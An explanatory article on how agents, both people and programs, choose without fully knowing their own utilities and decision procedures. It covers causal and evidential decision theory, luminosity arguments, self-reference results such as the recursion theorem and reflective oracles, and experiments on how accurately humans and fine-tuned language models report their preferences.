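# Acting Without Full Knowledge of One's Own Utility Function and Decision Procedure

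## What does it mean for an agent not to know itself?

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. The standard theory derives the act an agent ought to choose from what the agent believes, wants and can do. In textbook problems, the agent usually knows all of these things about itself, and also knows how it will turn them into a choice. People rarely know themselves that well. A smoker who plans to quit next month may be wrong about what he wants, and a computer program may contain no description of its own code. Philosophers, economists and researchers who work on artificial agents have asked how such agents choose, and how they ought to.

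### Expected utility

A choice about an umbrella, which comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, has all the parts of the standard theory in it. Someone is setting out on a long walk and can either take an umbrella or leave it at home. Her *credence* that it will rain, meaning her degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.6. Her *utility function* gives each possible outcome a number for how much she prefers it: 10 for staying dry with her hands free, 5 for staying dry with an umbrella to carry, 0 for getting wet. The expected utility of an act $A$ is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome $o$ is if she performs the act:

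$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Taking the umbrella guarantees her 5. Leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so leaving it is now better. The choice therefore depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between the utilities as well as their order (though multiplying every utility by the same positive factor, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't affect it). A walker might be certain that she likes free hands best and a soaking least, but still be unable to tell which of these two sets of numbers is hers. Both are then *candidate utility functions* for her, and she does not know whether to take the umbrella even though she is sure of the odds of rain.

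### Causal and evidential decision theory

The formula leaves one thing open, namely what it means to give an outcome a probability on the supposition that the agent performs the act. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probability. With $s$ ranging over the possible states of the world,

$$EU_{\mathrm{EDT}}(A) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid A)\,U(A \wedge s), \qquad P(s \mid A) = \frac{P(s \wedge A)}{P(A)}$$

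The act counts here as a piece of evidence, and the agent should choose the act on whose performance she expects the best results. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that she should choose the act that she expects to *bring about* the best results. One version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces to a letter that Robert Stalnaker wrote in 1972, is

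$$EU_{\mathrm{CDT}}(A) = \sum_{s} P(A > s)\,U(A \wedge s)$$

where $A > s$ stands for the conditional "if the agent did $A$, then $s$ would obtain". For the umbrella the two rules agree, since the walker has no reason to treat packing an umbrella as a cause of rain or as a sign of it.

EDT and CDT give different answers in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds 1,000 dollars, and an opaque box holds either a million dollars or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast that the agent would take that box alone. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and utility is simply money. The EDT formula gives 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000 for one box and 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000 for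 both, so the agent should take one. The CDT formula treats the contents of the opaque box as unaffected by the choice. If the agent's credence that the million is there is $x$, one box is worth 1,000,000$x$ and both are worth 1,000,000$x$ + 1,000, so she should take both, whatever $x$ is.

Defenders of one-boxing point out that one-boxers end up richer. Causal decision theorists answer that the problem is unusual and rewards irrationality. They can grant that a rational person would prepare for it by cultivating a disposition to take one box, and still hold that the act itself is irrational. Whoever is right, two people with the same beliefs and desires, facing the same boxes, can act differently because one decides by the causal formula and the other by the evidential one. Someone who has never faced such a problem may well not know which formula she uses.

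### Four things an agent may not know

In *Decision Theory without Luminosity*, the philosophers Isaacs and Levinstein call an agent's actual credences, utility function and available acts her *decision situation*. They point out that if she is certain of her decision situation and of the right rule for combining its parts, it follows from coherence alone that she can also be certain which act is rational. But they think it outlandish to suppose that anyone is always certain of her own decision situation.

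An agent may not know its own utility function. Isaacs and Levinstein mention people who think they want to lose weight more than they want a tasty snack, and are then surprised to find themselves eating another cookie. Their surprise suggests that their actual ranking differs from the one they would have reported, though they might have described their ranking correctly and had a lapse of self-control. An unknown utility function differs from an incomplete one. In the forum post *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans*, Wei Dai worries about a utility function that returns "I don't know" for some outcomes, such as those that involve unimaginably large numbers of people. If the function has no value for those outcomes, introspection can't find one.

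Credences are no easier to identify by introspection. Nobody can feel the difference between a credence of .523924357 and one of .523924358, to use Isaacs and Levinstein's numbers. Confusing those two is harmless, but they also describe an agent who has a high credence that it will rain tomorrow and is very unsure what that credence is. By the standard formula, she should accept a bet on rain at even odds, but she can't work that out without knowing her credence.

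An agent may also not know which acts are available to it. In another of their examples, John sees a 100-dollar bill on the sidewalk and bends down for it, but his back gives out and he spends three days in hospital. He thought he could pick up the money, but he couldn't. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the opposite case in *What are our options? (again)*. Bob rightly suspects that the button in front of him is a light switch, but he isn't certain. He can turn on the light by pressing it, but doesn't know that he can. Schwarz concludes that turning on the light should not count as one of Bob's options, because Bob ought to consider what pressing the button would do if it is not a switch.

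Listing only acts that the agent is sure she will manage does not work as a general repair, because she can doubt even whether she will manage to press a button. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, finds a general conflict between two requirements on options. They should contain no information of which the agent is unsure, yet they must be detailed enough to distinguish all the available acts. Often no description meets both requirements. The agent also cannot hedge against this uncertainty as she can when she is unsure of the weather. For example, John cannot collect 80 dollars by reaching four-fifths of the way to the ground.

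The last thing an agent may not know is its *decision procedure*, or implementation, which is the process in a program or a brain that turns beliefs and utilities into a choice. *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans* lists several procedures that a human might plausibly be running at once, including reinforcement learning (doing again what paid off before), rough reasoning about consequences, and acting out a social role such as "environmentalist" or "academic". Someone who gives up flying may think an argument about carbon persuaded her when she is actually copying other people in her role. This kind of ignorance can lead to the other kinds. A person who decides to become more of a consequentialist tends to assume that the part of her that reasons about consequences already holds all her real values, but Dai doubts that this assumption is safe. Some of those values may exist only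 as habits or roles, not as a ranking of outcomes.

### Having a utility function and knowing it

An agent can maximise a utility function that she has never correctly identified, because expected utility depends on her actual credences and utilities. The formula has no separate term for what she believes about them.

A thermostat is a minimal example of an agent that does not know itself. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1983) was willing to ascribe only three beliefs to it: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. In particular, "it doesn't know it is a thermostat". It also has no belief about its own setting, even though that setting, say 20 degrees, determines when the heating comes on. McCarthy chose the thermostat as a limiting case, since anyone can understand how it works without the concept of belief.

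More elaborate programs can have the same gap. As Isaacs and Levinstein note, a reinforcement learning program learns to maximise an expected reward that it represents explicitly as a number, but it can use that number without having any beliefs about it. They also imagine a robot servant called Hal, whose builders can give it any credences, utilities and decision function they like but lack the materials to make it certain of what they installed.

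Hal is merely unsure, but an agent can also be confidently wrong about itself. *Misinterpreting Yourself* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2025) models such an agent. He chooses to maximise the expectation of a utility function $v$, but when he looks back on his choices or predicts future ones, he thinks he is maximising a different function $\tilde v$. In the paper's main application, $v$ discounts the future consequences of today's act by a factor $\beta$, while $\tilde v$ uses a larger factor $\tilde\beta$, so he believes that he cares more about the future than he does. He remembers what he did but not the temporary circumstances that led him to do it, and he never revises his belief that he maximises $\tilde v$.

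Suppose a man smokes more than he predicted and won't consider impatience as the explanation. He comes to believe that smoking helps him concentrate or does him little harm, so he smokes even more. If his circumstances stay the same, he can come to predict his own smoking perfectly, but for the wrong reason. His mistake shows only when his circumstances change, as when a stressful period at work ends and he doesn't quit as he expected to. Accurate self-prediction is therefore weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems. This result comes from a model, and Heidhues and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has explicitly tested for such "apparent sophistication" in people, though they think it fits data on experienced payday-loan borrowers better than true self-knowledge does.

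An agent can have a utility function she does not know, on either of two views of what utilities are. If utilities measure the strength of desires in her head, introspection can miss them. Many decision theorists instead treat utilities as a compact description of the agent's preferences. It then sounds odd to say that she has utilities she is unaware of, but she may still not know what she prefers or which bets she would take. Isaacs and Levinstein observe that behavioural economists look at what people choose precisely because people's accounts of what they would do often turn out wrong.

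Formal models of ideal agents mostly avoid the issue by placing the agent outside the world it reasons about. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold all of it in his mind. He never has to think about himself. Emmy, like every real agent, lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She is smaller than it is, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it, and she is made of the same sort of parts, so her own reasoning is one more physical process she has to reason about.

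### Neighbouring kinds of uncertainty

The walker's doubt about rain is doubt about which outcome will follow, and she can have it while knowing her utilities exactly. But sometimes whether a doubt is about outcomes or utilities depends on how we describe the outcomes. Someone who orders an unfamiliar dish is unsure of the utility of "eating the dish", but if we describe the outcome as "having a pleasant meal", she knows its utility and is unsure whether she will get it.

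A theorist can go further and treat all self-ignorance as ordinary uncertainty, by adding "my utility function is the first candidate" and "my utility function is the second" to the list of possible states of the world. This works only partly. The walker's decision situation cannot, as Isaacs and Levinstein put it, vary freely from itself, whereas the weather can differ while everything about her stays the same. She also needs a common scale to average over the candidates, and neither candidate provides one.

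Changing values are different from a lack of self-knowledge. An agent may know exactly what it wants today and also know that it will want something else next year. Demski and Garrabrant ask how Emmy can be sure that she will not modify her original goals in undesirable ways, a problem she could face even with perfect knowledge of her present goals. The two problems overlap when an agent mistakes a temporary state for a lasting preference. Heidhues and colleagues describe an experiment by Haggag and co-authors (2018) in which people who were thirstier when they first tried a new drink wanted it more on later occasions, after that thirst had gone, because they had attributed its effect to their taste.

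Uncertainty about what is morally right is one form of normative uncertainty, which the EA Forum's *Normative uncertainty* describes as uncertainty about how to act when one is not certain of any single normative theory. A woman who finds a wallet may know that she would rather keep it but not know whether keeping it is morally permissible. She is then uncertain about morality but not about her utility function. Whether these two kinds of uncertainty are distinct depends on what utilities measure. The philosopher John Broome, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, takes utilities to measure which outcomes are objectively better, whatever anyone prefers, so on his reading doubt about utilities is doubt about what is good. If utilities measure preference, as most contemporary decision theorists assume, an agent can resolve either uncertainty and still have the other.

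Three questions remain about such an agent. Could it ever fully know its own utility function and decision procedure, or does something about being an agent rule that out? If it has to choose without that knowledge, should it act on its best guess about what it wants, act on what it in fact wants, or wait and learn more? And can several such agents cooperate for mutual gain when none of them is sure what it will want or how it will decide?

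## Can an agent know its own utility function and decision procedure perfectly?

An agent with perfect self-knowledge could always tell what it wanted and how strongly it wanted it. The philosopher Timothy Williamson calls a condition *luminous* if anyone in it can always know that she is, provided she pays enough attention. Feeling cold is a traditional example, since it seems that anyone who feels cold can tell that she does. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Williamson argued that no condition is luminous except, perhaps, trivial ones such as existing. If he is right, preferences and utilities aren't luminous either. Computer programs face a different limit, since a program can hold an exact copy of its own code and still be unable to work out what that code will do.

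### The argument from gradual change

Someone wakes up freezing at dawn, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. All morning she attends to nothing except whether she feels cold. Divide the morning into milliseconds, from $t_0$ to $t_n$. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, sets out Williamson's argument as four claims that cannot all be true:

1. At $t_0$ she feels cold.
2. At $t_n$ she does not feel cold.
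3. Luminosity: if she feels cold at $t_i$, she knows at $t_i$ that she feels cold.
4. Margin for error: if she knows at $t_i$ that she feels cold, she still feels cold at $t_{i+1}$.

She feels cold at $t_0$, so by luminosity she knows that she does, and so by the margin for error she feels cold at $t_1$. Repeating these two steps for $t_2$, $t_3$ and so on leads to the conclusion that she feels cold at noon, when in fact she feels hot. The example stipulates how she feels at the start and end of the morning, so either luminosity or the margin for error must be false, and Williamson rejects luminosity.

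This looks a lot like the old paradox in which one hair never makes the difference between bald and not bald, so everyone is bald. The margin for error therefore needs independent support. Williamson derives it from the idea that knowledge has to be safe from error. In Srinivasan's illustration, someone looks out of the window and correctly believes that it is raining, but a prankster has put up a screen showing a picture of rain. She doesn't know that it is raining, because she would have believed it even if the rain had just stopped. Similarly, in the last millisecond at which the woman feels cold, her sensations are almost exactly the same as they are a millisecond later. If she would still believe then that she was cold, she would be wrong, so she was right a millisecond earlier partly by luck.

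The argument has a gap, because safety excludes false beliefs in similar situations, and the woman may stop believing that she is cold at the very moment she stops being cold. Srinivasan fills the gap with an empirical claim about people. Someone who looks at a jar of 1,000 marbles and believes that it holds a lot of marbles will be disposed to believe the same of a jar of 999. Similarly, even if the woman happens to drop her belief on time, she could easily have kept it a little longer. The conclusion therefore applies to creatures whose dispositions to believe are as coarse as ours, and Srinivasan grants that there could be other creatures for whom feeling cold is luminous.

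### From tea to coffee

The argument carries over to preferences. Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee in January, but her taste drifts over the year until she prefers coffee in December. The drift is too slow for her to notice from one minute to the next. If tea starts 10 units of utility ahead and ends 10 units behind, it loses less than 0.0001 units a minute. At the last minute when she still prefers tea, she cannot know that she does, because she could easily have made the same judgement a minute later, when the preference had gone.

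Her ignorance does her almost no harm, since the two drinks are then worth nearly the same to her. For most of the year, she can know which one she prefers. The same holds for more complicated choices. If her estimate of each utility is off by at most $\varepsilon$, then so is her estimate of each expected utility, because an expected utility is an average of utilities. The act she picks is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one.

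Exact utilities are harder to know than preferences. "Tea is ahead by exactly 3.2 units" is true for a minute at most, and false just before and after. The same goes for every exact figure, so the woman is never in a position to know one. De Rizzo (2025), in *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs*, discusses a similar case of Williamson's, in which Mr Magoo looks out of his window at a tree 666 inches tall. He can know that it is neither 60 nor 6,000 inches tall, but he cannot know its exact height in inches. Likewise, the woman can know in March that she much prefers tea without knowing exactly how much.

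Decision theory works with credences more than with knowledge, but Williamson extended the argument to probabilities too. According to Isaacs and Levinstein, he argues that no non-trivial condition has probability 1 on the agent's evidence whenever it obtains. The argument is less of a threat to justified belief. Berker points out in *Luminosity Regained* that people can be justified in believing something false, for example that a book is on the desk at home when a burglar has just taken it. Justification therefore needs no margin for error. The woman may be justified in believing that she prefers tea for as long as she does prefer it, and for several minutes afterwards. So even if Williamson's argument works, it rules out only guaranteed knowledge and guaranteed certainty. She can still have good estimates of her own utilities, which are enough for most choices.

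### Does judging that one is cold help to make it so?

Berker also thinks the argument fails on its own terms. Feeling cold and judging that one feels cold may not be separate things in the way that the air and a thermometer are. On a *constitutive* view, the feeling consists partly in the judgement. Berker needs only a weak version of this view, on which someone who has done everything she can to decide whether she feels cold believes that she feels cold only if she really does. Her belief then cannot outlast the feeling, even in a similar situation that never came about, which removes the support for the margin for error. On the constitutive view, it is no accident that her belief changes at exactly the right moment, though it would be a lucky accident if a belief about the temperature outdoors did.

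Williamson's second defence uses degrees of confidence. A millisecond after the feeling stops, the woman may no longer believe outright that she is cold, but she is still nearly as confident of it as before, and that confidence is misplaced. Srinivasan supports him with the case of Mirra, who sees a row of real barns in front of a row of fake ones. Mirra believes something outright once her confidence reaches 70%. She is 70% confident that the front row is real and 69% confident that the back row is, so everything she believes outright about them is true. Yet it seems odd to say that she *knows* the front row is a row of barns.

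Berker finds this standard too strict. He imagines a creature whose confidence that it is cold exactly tracks how cold it feels, and falls below the level needed for belief just when the feeling stops counting as cold. He argues that its beliefs could not be more reliable. He compares the creature to a light that turns red when a room gets too hot. No physical light can change colour instantly, but people would still rely on it, and rightly. Srinivasan answers that such tracking is not the ideal. In her example, Henry watches a glass fill with water, and his confidence that it is at least half full always equals the fraction that is full. When the glass is only a fifth full, he is 20% confident, even though anyone can see that it is nowhere near half full. This seems a good answer to the claim that the creature could not be more reliable, but a weaker answer to the comparison with the light.

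Later work has not settled the matter. Goldstein and Waxman (2020), in *Losing confidence in luminosity*, define an agent's confidence in a proposition as the objective chance that she will rely on it in practical reasoning. On this definition, they conclude that Williamson's requirement about confidence is false in many cases, but that luminosity still fails because knowledge requires high confidence. De Rizzo defends luminosity for one kind of state, belief. People usually find out whether they believe that it will rain by thinking about the weather, not by looking inward. If so, their confidence that they *believe* it will rain could jump from 0 to 1 as soon as their confidence in rain reaches the level needed for belief, leaving no stretch of misplaced confidence just below that level. De Rizzo treats experiments on how well people monitor their own perceptual judgements as tentative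 support.

Berker argues that Williamson has to show, condition by condition, that there is no constitutive connection between the condition and the agent's judgement that it holds. This would be difficult for a plain preference. When someone thinks it over and sincerely concludes that she would rather have tea, her conclusion may well be part of what makes it true. But nobody ever concludes that she prefers tea by exactly 3.2418 units, so no such judgement can help to make her exact utilities what they are.

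An agent would have to know the relative sizes of the gaps between her utilities exactly, since only these affect her choices. The walker whose utilities were 10 for free hands, 5 for carrying an umbrella and 0 for a soaking is indifferent between carrying the umbrella for certain and taking an even chance of free hands or a soaking. To know that 5 is exactly right, she would have to know that she is indifferent when the chance of free hands is 50% but not when it is 50.001%. Her judgement is least reliable in near-ties like this. Berker's reply may show that she can still know she prefers tea, but it doesn't show that she can know her exact utilities.

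### If utilities only summarise preferences

The discussion so far has assumed, with *realists* about utility, that utilities are something in the agent's mind that she might fail to detect. *Constructivists*, who think that a utility function only summarises her preferences, appeal to a theorem John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. If an agent's preferences between gambles meet a few conditions, some utility function exists whose expected value ranks all gambles exactly as she does. One condition is that she can compare any two gambles, and another is that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. On this view the function adds nothing to the preferences, so a constructivist can object that it makes no sense to speak of a hidden utility function.

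But an agent who doesn't know all her preferences can't fully know the utility function that summarises them. The average height of a class depends only on the pupils' heights, yet a teacher who hasn't measured them doesn't know it. A utility function summarises preferences over endlessly many gambles, most of which the agent has never thought about. If preferring an option means being disposed to choose it, she can also be wrong about what she prefers. Suppose a man is sure he would turn down a job abroad, but accepts as soon as he is offered one. A constructivist doesn't have to say that he secretly longed to travel. But unless his preferences changed when the offer came, he was wrong about what he would choose, and he would have given the wrong utilities if asked. Experiments are needed to find out how often people make such mistakes.

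Constructivism at least suggests a way to find out one's utilities. We could offer the walker a choice between her umbrella and a gamble with a 50% chance of free hands and otherwise a soaking. If she took the gamble, we would lower the chance to 25%, and if she kept the umbrella, we would raise it to 75%. Each answer halves the range that contains the chance at which she would be indifferent, so twenty answers narrow it to about one part in a million. Someone with stable preferences who always answered correctly could learn her utilities this way as precisely as she needed, though in general no finite number of answers would give an exact value.

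Real people would start to answer unreliably after far fewer than twenty questions. Their answers may also break the theorem's conditions. No utility function can summarise the preferences of someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, so for a constructivist she has no utility function to know.

### How a program can contain its own code

A program can store a number in digital memory and read it back exactly. Srinivasan allows that a condition could be luminous for a creature whose confidence jumped abruptly at the condition's boundary, and a program that looks up its stored utility for tea is close to being such a creature. So the argument from gradual change is much weaker against such programs than against people.

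It may still seem that no program could contain a *complete* description of itself. The description would be part of the program, so it would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, from 1938, removes this worry. Write $\varphi_e$ for the function that program $e$ computes, and let $f$ be any computable procedure that turns the text of one program into the text of another. Then there is a program $e$ such that

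$$\varphi_e = \varphi_{f(e)}$$

For example, let $f$ take any text $x$ and return a program that carries out some task with $x$ available to it. The theorem guarantees a program $e$ that behaves exactly as $f(e)$ does, so $e$ carries out the task with its own text available. A programmer can therefore include "get my own source code" as a step in any program.

The trick is to use one piece of text twice, as the following instruction in English does:

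> Print the following text, then print it again in quotation marks: "Print the following text, then print it again in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole instruction. The words outside the quotation marks are the directions and the words inside are the text to copy, so no third copy is necessary. Programmers call a program that prints its own text a *quine*. Demski and Garrabrant use the same method in a model where an agent and its universe are two programs that refer to each other.

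A program whose source code spells out its utility function and decision procedure can have a complete and correct copy of both. Not every program has such a copy, and a person has no written description of her own brain to consult.

Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent inside its environment is too small to hold a detailed model of it, and that environment includes the agent itself. The agent can still know all of its code, because the code can stay the same while the contents of its memory keep changing. But it cannot reserve one part of its memory for a complete and current record of everything in that memory. A memory of $n$ bits has $2^n$ possible states, while a section of $k$ bits has only $2^k$, which is too few to represent every state of the whole if $k$ is smaller than $n$. This limit matters if the agent's utilities depend on a great deal that it has learned, although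 it can still look up any single item when it needs to.

### Knowing the code without knowing what it will do

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no general method can determine, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. For example, suppose a checking program could always determine whether another program will ever order coffee. Take any program $P$, and write a new one that runs $P$ and orders coffee if $P$ finishes. The new program orders coffee exactly when $P$ finishes (assuming $P$ itself never orders any), so we could use the checker to determine whether $P$ finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every $P$.

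Whether a program always picks the option that maximises a particular utility function is also a question about what it computes. An agent that has its own code but no labels showing what each part is for therefore cannot rely on a general method for finding out which utility function, if any, the code maximises. It might still find out in its own case, because Rice's theorem only rules out methods that work for every program. Many programs are easy to analyse. For example, if a program always makes its choice within an hour, anyone with a copy can find out what it will choose by running it.

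Knowing the decision *before* it is made is harder for the agent itself than for this outsider. Suppose the decision takes $T$ steps in total. If the agent ran a full simulation of that decision as part of making it, the simulation alone would take at least $T$ steps, leaving none for anything else. The simulation would also contain another simulation, which would contain another, and the agent would never finish. It would need a shortcut, such as noticing a line in its code that makes it order tea whenever the time is before noon.

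No shortcut correctly predicts every agent's choice. Let $F$ be any program that takes the text of another program as input and predicts whether that program will order tea or coffee. By the recursion theorem, there is a program $D$ that obtains its own text, runs $F$ on it, and orders the opposite of what $F$ predicts. Logicians call this a *diagonal argument*. It holds however fast $F$ is, because $D$ needs only a few more steps than $F$. If $D$'s beliefs about its own order come from $F$, $D$ can never be both certain and right about that order in advance.

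This result is narrow. $D$ can know every line of its own code, including the line that makes it contradict $F$. Someone else can predict $D$ correctly by running a copy and not telling $D$ the result. Most agents also don't act to contradict predictions about themselves, and one that predicts it will order tea, and then does, has predicted itself correctly. Certainty about one's own choice can cause other problems, as in the five-and-ten problem that Demski and Garrabrant describe, where an agent that reasons about its own code takes five dollars when it could have had ten. The diagonal argument also requires the prediction to be certain. If $D$ gives each drink a credence of one half, it has no definite prediction to contradict.

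### Reflective oracles

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano developed this way out in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). In the theory of computation, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers a program's questions. Here, each question is whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than a number $p$. The program in question may toss coins and consult the same oracle, but it must be certain to finish with an output of 0 or 1. A *reflective* oracle has to answer yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below $p$. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

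Suppose the contrary program has access to such an oracle, and let 1 stand for coffee. The program queries whether its own probability of ordering coffee is greater than one half. It orders tea if the answer is yes and coffee if it is no. Let $q$ be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that the program orders coffee with probability $1-q$.

- If $1-q$ were above one half, the oracle would have to answer yes every time. Then $q = 1$ and the program would never order coffee, which is a contradiction.
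- If $1-q$ were below one half, the oracle would have to answer no every time. Then $q = 0$ and the program would always order coffee, which is also a contradiction.
- If $1-q$ is exactly one half, the oracle may answer at random, and it does so with $q = \tfrac{1}{2}$. Everything is consistent.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a single oracle can meet these conditions for all such questions at once. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem, as do the standard proofs that a game has an equilibrium if its players may randomise. Agents with a reflective oracle can reason about themselves and about other agents as powerful as they are. They get correct information about probabilities, so the contrary program can learn that it is equally likely to order tea or coffee, but not which it will order.

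The other drawback is that no computer can be a reflective oracle. If one could, a program could estimate the probability that the oracle answers yes when asked whether this same program outputs 1 with a probability above one half. A close enough estimate would show either that the probability of a yes is above one third or that it is below two thirds. In the first case the program outputs 0, so the oracle should never answer yes. In the second it outputs 1, so the oracle should always answer yes. Either way, the oracle's answers violate the conditions that define it. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that a computer can approximate a reflective oracle's answers as closely as one likes if it runs for long enough. But there is no general way to tell how long is enough, so an agent that has to choose by a deadline can't be sure that its guess about itself is good.

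## How accurately do people and language models report what drives their choices?

The limits on self-knowledge described so far leave open how accurate an agent's guesses about itself are in practice. Psychologists have measured this by changing something about a choice, checking whether people then choose differently, and asking them for their reasons. More recently, researchers have run similar experiments on language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it.

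### Influences that people miss

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, showed 52 shoppers a row of four pairs of nylon stockings and asked which pair was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. None mentioned position as a reason. When interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually all the shoppers denied it.

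In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later had to name a detergent. The pair "ocean" and "moon" was meant to make them think of "Tide". Across eight such cues, the share of target answers rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they explained their answers in other ways, for example by saying that their mothers used Tide.

People also reported influences that the experiments did not detect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk woman accidentally lets her baby drown, and removed a description of the baby's messy crib from some copies. Removing it had no detectable effect on how moving the students found the scene. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact, and students who had not read it predicted much the same effect. Nisbett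 and Wilson concluded that people explain their reactions by applying a general theory of what causes such reactions, not by observing the causes in their own minds, so their explanations are correct when the theory happens to be.

These experiments can't show how often people are wrong in everyday life, because Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which they expected errors (though they were no better than their participants at predicting what would have an effect). *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking experiment concerns the causes of a decision process, whereas introspection should only be expected to reveal the process itself. A shopper might know that she looked along the row and put off choosing until she had seen every pair, without knowing that this habit made her more likely to choose the last one. That seems a fair defence of introspection, but a shopper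 who wants to predict her own choices needs to know about the effect of position too. Her mistake is about her decision procedure, and since the stockings were identical, the experiment gives no reason to think she was wrong about what she wanted from them.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, and on some trials secretly presented them with the face they had rejected. Participants failed to notice conspicuous switches and gave reasons for a choice they had not made, which the researchers called *choice blindness*. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that interviews afterwards confirmed the effect was real, which counts against the possibility that some participants noticed but were too embarrassed to mention it. McLaughlin and Somerville (2013),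 in *Choice Blindness in Financial Decision Making*, report that in later experiments many people still missed such switches when the experimenters accounted for attention, engagement and social pressure.

When someone explains why she chose a face she had rejected, her explanation cannot be an accurate memory of what made her choose it. This doesn't show that she invents her reasons when nobody has tricked her, because false information about which face she picked could mislead even someone who usually remembers her reasons well.

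### Reporting how much each attribute matters

Many choices involve trading off several attributes, such as the size of a home against the traffic outside. If an option $o$ has the value $o_i$ on attribute $i$, and the agent gives that attribute the weight $w_i$, a simple utility function is

$$U(o) = \sum_i w_i\,o_i$$

Researchers can estimate from someone's choices how much weight she gives each attribute, then compare those weights with the ones she reports. They usually measure the match with a correlation, $r$, which is 1 if plotting one set of weights against the other gives a rising straight line and 0 if the two sets have no linear relationship. Earlier studies of people typically found correlations between 0.40 and 0.70, according to *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools. A report can be wrong even when the correlation is 1. Someone with weights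 of 60, 40 and 20 might report 40, 20 and 0, which correlates perfectly but implies that the third attribute doesn't matter to her.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found that people had better self-knowledge than most earlier work had suggested. They recruited 300 people for each of three experiments. Each person made 100 choices between homes or films that differed on nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each one. The average correlation between the reported weights and those inferred from the choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two experiments on homes, and 0.57 in the one on films. About half the participants in the home experiments relied on a single attribute, so they only had to say which one it was. Excluding such people lowered the averages to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

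Morris and colleagues then showed other people all of a participant's choices and paid them to guess the weights accurately. The participants knew their own weights better than the observers did. This counts against the view that people know their reasons only through general theories or by observing their own behavior, since the observers could use both methods.

Participants knew less about their decision procedure than about the weights they gave to attributes. Only about 40% fitted the standard model, in which a person weighs up all the attributes, and the others took shortcuts such as looking only at the most important one. Their reports of which shortcuts they took were better than chance, but the standardised regression coefficients were only 0.22 to 0.27, compared with 0.52 to 0.74 for the weights. This may be partly because it is harder to tell from 100 choices which shortcut someone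 took than how they weighted the attributes.

These results are compatible with the stockings experiment. Morris and colleagues asked about attributes they had shown their participants, whereas it never occurred to the shoppers that position could matter. A questionnaire about size and traffic would not have detected an effect of position either.

Moral choices add a difficulty, because people's answers vary from one day to the next. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people, over three to five sessions, which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependants. When the same pair came up again, people changed their answer 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the pair.

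Participants who completed all five sessions also scored how much each feature had influenced them, and the researchers compared these scores with each feature's importance in a model fitted to that person's choices. Surprisingly, the two differed most among the people whose answers were most stable, probably because they relied on few features but said that more mattered. The difference between groups was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and not significant when people ranked the features instead of scoring them. This is weak evidence that someone can choose consistently and still misdescribe her reasons. People whose answers keep changing may have no single set of weights for a report to match.

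### Giving a language model new preferences

Researchers who study people have to estimate preferences that already exist, but Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, could give their subjects new ones. They *fine-tuned* two language models that OpenAI released in 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini (that is, they trained the finished models further on a set of examples). They invented 100 choosers, such as Macbeth buying a condo and Thor buying a refrigerator. For each chooser, they drew five random weights between −100 and 100 for attributes such as ceiling height, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The training examples were 50 choices by each character and never included the weights.

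The researchers then had each model make 50 new choices for every character and estimated the weights behind them. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had largely learned the preferences. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making such a choice and report only how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The models couldn't see their earlier choices, so they couldn't infer the weights from them. Their reports correlated with the weights they actually used at 0.54 and 0.50, accounting for roughly a quarter of the variation in those weights.

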